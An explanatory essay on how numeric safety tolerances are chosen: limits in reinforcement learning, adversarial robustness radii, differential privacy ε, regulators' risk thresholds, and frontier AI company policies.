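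A shared limit is worth keeping because it lets researchers compare algorithms, but that isn't evidence that 25 is safe. Some researchers set the limit task by task instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that this keeps the test informative, because the limit is neither too loose nor too tight for the task. In its experiments with a limit of 20 on every task, returns fell to near zero for all methods on two tasks, pushing a box and pressing buttons. In *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, users can adjust the limit to make a task harder or easier, so there, as in the other cases, the limit works as a difficulty setting.

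The number also changes meaning when it moves to a different formula. The original 25 limits a plain sum of costs over an episode. In a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, a robot that behaves unsafely at every step has a total cost of about 100, so a limit of 25 lets it behave unsafely in a quarter of its steps, or 250 times in a 1,000-step episode. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) therefore requires the limit to be on the same scale as the cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the 25 into a per-step threshold by multiplying it by 1 − γ. This gives 0.25 at γ = 0.99 and 0.025 at γ = 0.999, and only the second matches 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

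Tetteh and Fleming measured how costly the worst episodes can be when a limit applies only to the average. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, a standard algorithm's cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, while three algorithms that exceeded the limit had returns of about 25. Applying the limit to the average cost of the worst tenth would restrict those costly episodes, but on this task every method they tried lost nearly all its return before meeting the stricter limit. On some running tasks, several methods met it and still ran well. The same limit can therefore be easy to meet in one environment and out of reach in another.

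### The radius of 8/255

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. To test image classifiers, researchers commonly let an attacker change each color value of each pixel by at most ε. Here ε limits the attacker, so a larger value makes the requirement on the classifier stricter. Color values run from 0 to 255, and the usual ε of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8, about 3 percent of that range.

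In an influential early paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a radius of 8 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They wanted the permitted changes to capture how similar two images look to a person, but they gave no specific reason for choosing 8. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack they reported.

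Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) standardized the number in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They took these values from earlier papers and justified them on the grounds that the true label should stay the same within the radius. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) gives the same reason and uses 4/255 for photographs of house numbers, where low contrast makes small changes visible. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use 8/255 as their main radius but reduce it to 3/255 for one set of grayscale images, also to keep the true labels unchanged.

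This is a better justification than Safety Gym has for 25, because people can check it by looking at the images. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) checked CIFAR-10 images and found that the changes were barely detectable at a radius of 16, while the object was hard to recognize at 30. The radius also has an absolute ceiling, because an attacker who can change each value by more than half the range can make any image uniformly gray. Mądry and colleagues used this limit to cast doubt on an earlier paper that had reported 70 percent accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

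Training can also overfit to a fixed radius. Teymourian and colleagues describe a failure in which a network trained with little compute at a single radius, such as 8/255, learns to resist changes of some sizes but not others. In one of their plots, accuracy under a simple attack dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. A developer who tested only the larger change would wrongly conclude that the network was robust.

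### A radius that certifies wrong answers

If the radius is too large, a classifier can meet the requirement only by mislabeling some images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a network that was mathematically proven, for 87 percent of MNIST test digits, to give the original label to every image within a radius of 0.4.

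A change of that size can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits with an automated method and 50 by hand, all within the radius, and asked 40 people to label samples of them. For 37 percent of the automated images and 88 percent of the handmade ones, at least 70 percent of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Images altered within the radius | Network agrees with the people |
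|---|---|
| Made automatically | 63% |
| Made by hand | 12% |

On the automated images, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time. The network behaved as certified, and the proof is correct. But under the certificate's definition, the original label still counts as correct after the digit has changed.

Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns image x into something people would label differently. A network that resists only changes smaller than ε\*(x) may still fail on larger changes that don't affect what the image shows, while one that also resists larger changes will keep the old label on some images that people would now label differently. Since ε\*(x) varies between images, a radius that suits one image may not suit another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

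Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to sizeable changes, so the experiment doesn't show that 8/255 is too large for photographs. But they cite a case in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet category. Using a smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem either. On the digits that people relabeled, even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. They call for more careful choices of radius, and their result is a reason not to assume that the stricter of two tolerances is the safer one.

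### What people already risk

Regulators have had to choose acceptable levels of risk for much longer than AI researchers have. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators set these levels in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and others look at the risks society accepts from comparable industries. Few systematically analyze costs and benefits, and most appear to copy numbers from other regulators.

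The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its limit on a risk that people already live with. Its safety goals limit a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The commission also compared nuclear power with coal, which was nuclear power's main competitor at the time.

Plaut and colleagues' agent, which asks a mentor for help, has an allowance of the same kind but without the reduction. It is permitted to cause catastrophes about as often as the mentor's own actions would. This is easy to defend when one agent replaces one person, since nobody is worse off than before, but harder when the agent operates on a much larger scale.

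Suppose a nurse on a telephone helpline gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers. At 5,000 answers a year, that is one dangerous answer in 20 years. A chatbot with the same error rate that answers 10 million questions a day gives 100 dangerous answers a day. If nurses would otherwise have answered all those questions, the total harm is unchanged. But most of the people asking would never have called a nurse, so for them it is fairer to compare the chatbot with whatever they would have done instead, which may have been safer or more dangerous.

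Different nurses make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them. A chatbot may give the same wrong dose to everyone who describes a symptom in a certain way, and an attacker who finds a wording that produces harmful advice can reuse it. But a developer who discovers the mistake can correct it everywhere at once. Matching nurses' error rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for a small trial, but a wide deployment needs a lower rate unless it clearly replaces something at least as dangerous.

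A baseline can also change over time. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the *increase* in risk that a system causes. They would set this limit in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark deaths. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market. Suppose it does, the yearly chance of some disaster starts at 1 percent, and each new model may add half a percentage point. Ten models could then raise the risk to 6 percent without any company exceeding its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

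### Budgets for harm

A regulator can instead decide how much harm is acceptable in total and divide it among the activities that might cause it. The best-known result of this method comes from aviation in the United States, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

AMC 25.1309, a European certification guidance document, bases its limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure partly on accident records and partly on an assumed round number. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all system failures together is one such accident per ten million flight-hours. For a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year, that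 would allow about ten a year. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, an assumption it calls arbitrary, and allots each one a hundredth of the total, which is one in a billion.

How a risk limit is divided among hazards matters as much as the total. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. The total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but one hazard can now reach more than three times its old limit if the others are negligible. Koessler and colleagues give the general rule that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period.

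Many regulators use two numbers, one above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one below which it needs no further attention. If a risk falls between them, the operator has to reduce it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a member of the public, UK nuclear industry, per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
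| 1,000 deaths, UK transport of dangerous substances, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 deaths, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, per year | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The last two rows concern accidents of the same size, but the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter. Part of the gap may be because the limits cover different amounts of activity. Regulators agree much more about the acceptable risk to a single person. Many set it at one in a million per year, though Koessler and colleagues suspect they agree because regulators copied each other.

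Copying a number from another industry is harder to justify for AI, because there may be no comparable industry. One alternative comes from shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, measuring benefit by company revenue, and held ships to the same ratio. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances.

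### From a yearly budget to one action

Suppose a company runs AI agents that maintain computer systems in hospitals, and a regulator will tolerate an average of one serious incident a year across all of them. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Total budget | 1 incident a year |
| Keep half in reserve for causes nobody has thought of | 0.5 |
| Divide the rest equally among four known causes, one of which is deleting patient records | 0.125 |
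| 50,000 agents, each taking 200 actions an hour for 2,000 hours a year | 20 billion actions |
| One action in 1,000 could delete patient records | 20 million risky actions |
| Backups prevent serious harm in nine cases out of ten | 2 million chances of an incident |
| Divide 0.125 by 2 million | δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

An agent may therefore wrongly delete records in about one of every 16 million actions that could delete them. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent meets this limit by testing alone would take 48 million trials without a failure.

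Anyone who disagrees with this δ can point to the line of the calculation they reject, which they can't do with an inherited limit such as 25. If the company doubles the number of agents, δ has to be halved. If an agent that deletes records also tends to delete the backups, the backups prevent nothing, and δ has to be ten times smaller. If the backups worked 99 times out of 100, δ could be ten times larger, so the company can improve its safeguards instead of its agents.

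The first line is still a value judgment. The company's customers, its competitors and the patients may disagree about whether one incident a year is acceptable, and measuring the agents will not settle the question.

### The privacy ε

In one field, a government agency has had to choose a literal ε in public. Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one person. A computer adds random noise to the figures before release. The method satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

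Pr(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(result from D′ is in S)

At ε = 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

The US Census Bureau used this method for the 2020 census. In June 2021, it announced a total ε of 19.61 for the population figures that states use to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. An earlier test version had used 12.2, and the bureau raised the figure after data users asked for more accuracy. The bureau thus chose ε based on how accurate the figures had to be for their main uses, and accepted the level of privacy that resulted.

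As a guarantee, 19.61 is very weak, because it allows one person's data to make a result about 300 million times as likely. But this is the worst case, in which an attacker combines every published table. The bureau spread the total over many statistics, so each one reveals much less. The defense of 19.61 therefore depends on how well real attacks work.

Other organizations have published less. In *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who used differential privacy and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public registry in which organizations would state their ε values and the reasons for them. The registry would let outsiders compare values and would embarrass any organization that had no reason to give, though publishing a value wouldn't make it right.

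The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge vendors' privacy claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever identify a person in a database. One item to check is the unit of privacy, which defines what counts as one person's data. If a shop protects each purchase with ε = 1, a customer who makes 100 purchases may have an ε of 100. A buyer who compared products only by their values of ε would miss this.

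### Risk thresholds for AI

Developers of advanced AI could set a tolerance of this kind too. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm can be. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues contrast this with a capability threshold, which requires the developer to add safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as give a novice useful help with making a weapon. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

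The argument for risk thresholds is that they measure what people care about. A company can express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and apply the same limit to both. With capability thresholds alone, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the number in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

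The main argument against hard limits on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A hard limit also gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate stages of an attack, so that nobody can see what the final figure will be. That helps, but small biases at each stage still multiply when the estimates are combined. If each of five stages has a 50 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If every expert says 40 percent, the estimate falls to 1 percent.

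One proposal is that companies should use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first state the risk it will accept, then trace how a model could cause harm, and then look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would rest on capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the accepted risk implicit in a judgment about where a capability becomes dangerous. Unless the company publishes the number and its reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the capability threshold is in the right place.

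Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears that risk. They also note that companies already set this level implicitly whenever they release a model.

### Quantitative guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove that a system stays within its tolerance. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes count as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome. They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to very high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. They conclude that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide guarantees at least as strict as those standards.

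Critics doubt that the first two parts are possible outside narrow settings. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that nobody has models or data detailed enough to cover threats like an engineered virus. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's AI government, for example, needed a world model with an error of about 10⁻¹³. The specification can also fail, as it did for the certified digit classifier, whose sound proof guaranteed wrong answers.

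The objection is weaker for systems built for a narrow task. Engineers have good models of a power grid or an insulin pump, and a bound that holds for every plausible model of a patient would be useful even if it were loose. For a general-purpose assistant, a figure like one in a billion would currently come mostly from the assumptions behind it.

OpenAI takes a middle position. In September 2026 it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level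 of capability brings new complexity.

### What companies and regulators now state

Most company policies describe their limits in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organization that tests AI models, lists nine companies that set capability thresholds, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends what is sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. The 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of such harm.

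In September 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time, to its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, given suitable tools and access, discover new security flaws and work out how to attack "many well-protected systems" with little human direction. This shows the advantage of stating a threshold in words. Testers could gather evidence on whether Astra met the description, but nobody would have known how to show that it raised the yearly risk of a disastrous cyberattack by more than, say, 0.1 percentage points. However, people can still disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-protected", and about whether safeguards are sufficient.

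A company can also change its own threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. A limit protects less against wishful thinking if the company can rewrite it while a model is approaching it, though there may be good reasons to revise a policy when a model exposes gaps in it.

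OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection for research, internal use and public release. It includes a specific figure for speed, stating that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company can test that figure directly, unlike a probability of catastrophe. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what a model could do in that time.

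METR notes that the policies of xAI and Magic, unlike most, heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks. xAI's framework of August 2025 limits a model to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and to a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check both figures, but neither has a stated connection to an amount of harm. If failures were independent, a model at the one-in-20 limit would have a 64 percent chance of answering at least one of 20 restricted queries.

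The law has so far followed the same pattern. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, but it describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI define measurable tiers of risk for each danger and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also use estimates of risk, but the companies choose the values. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, adopts the definitions in the California and EU laws and warns that the Preparedness Framework may use different ones. For example, an incident with 60 deaths is a catastrophe under the California law but falls well short of severe harm in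 the Preparedness Framework.

In the United States, minimum standards for the internal controls of six AI companies are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. To check whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the auditor would need a stated tolerance, which someone would first have to choose.
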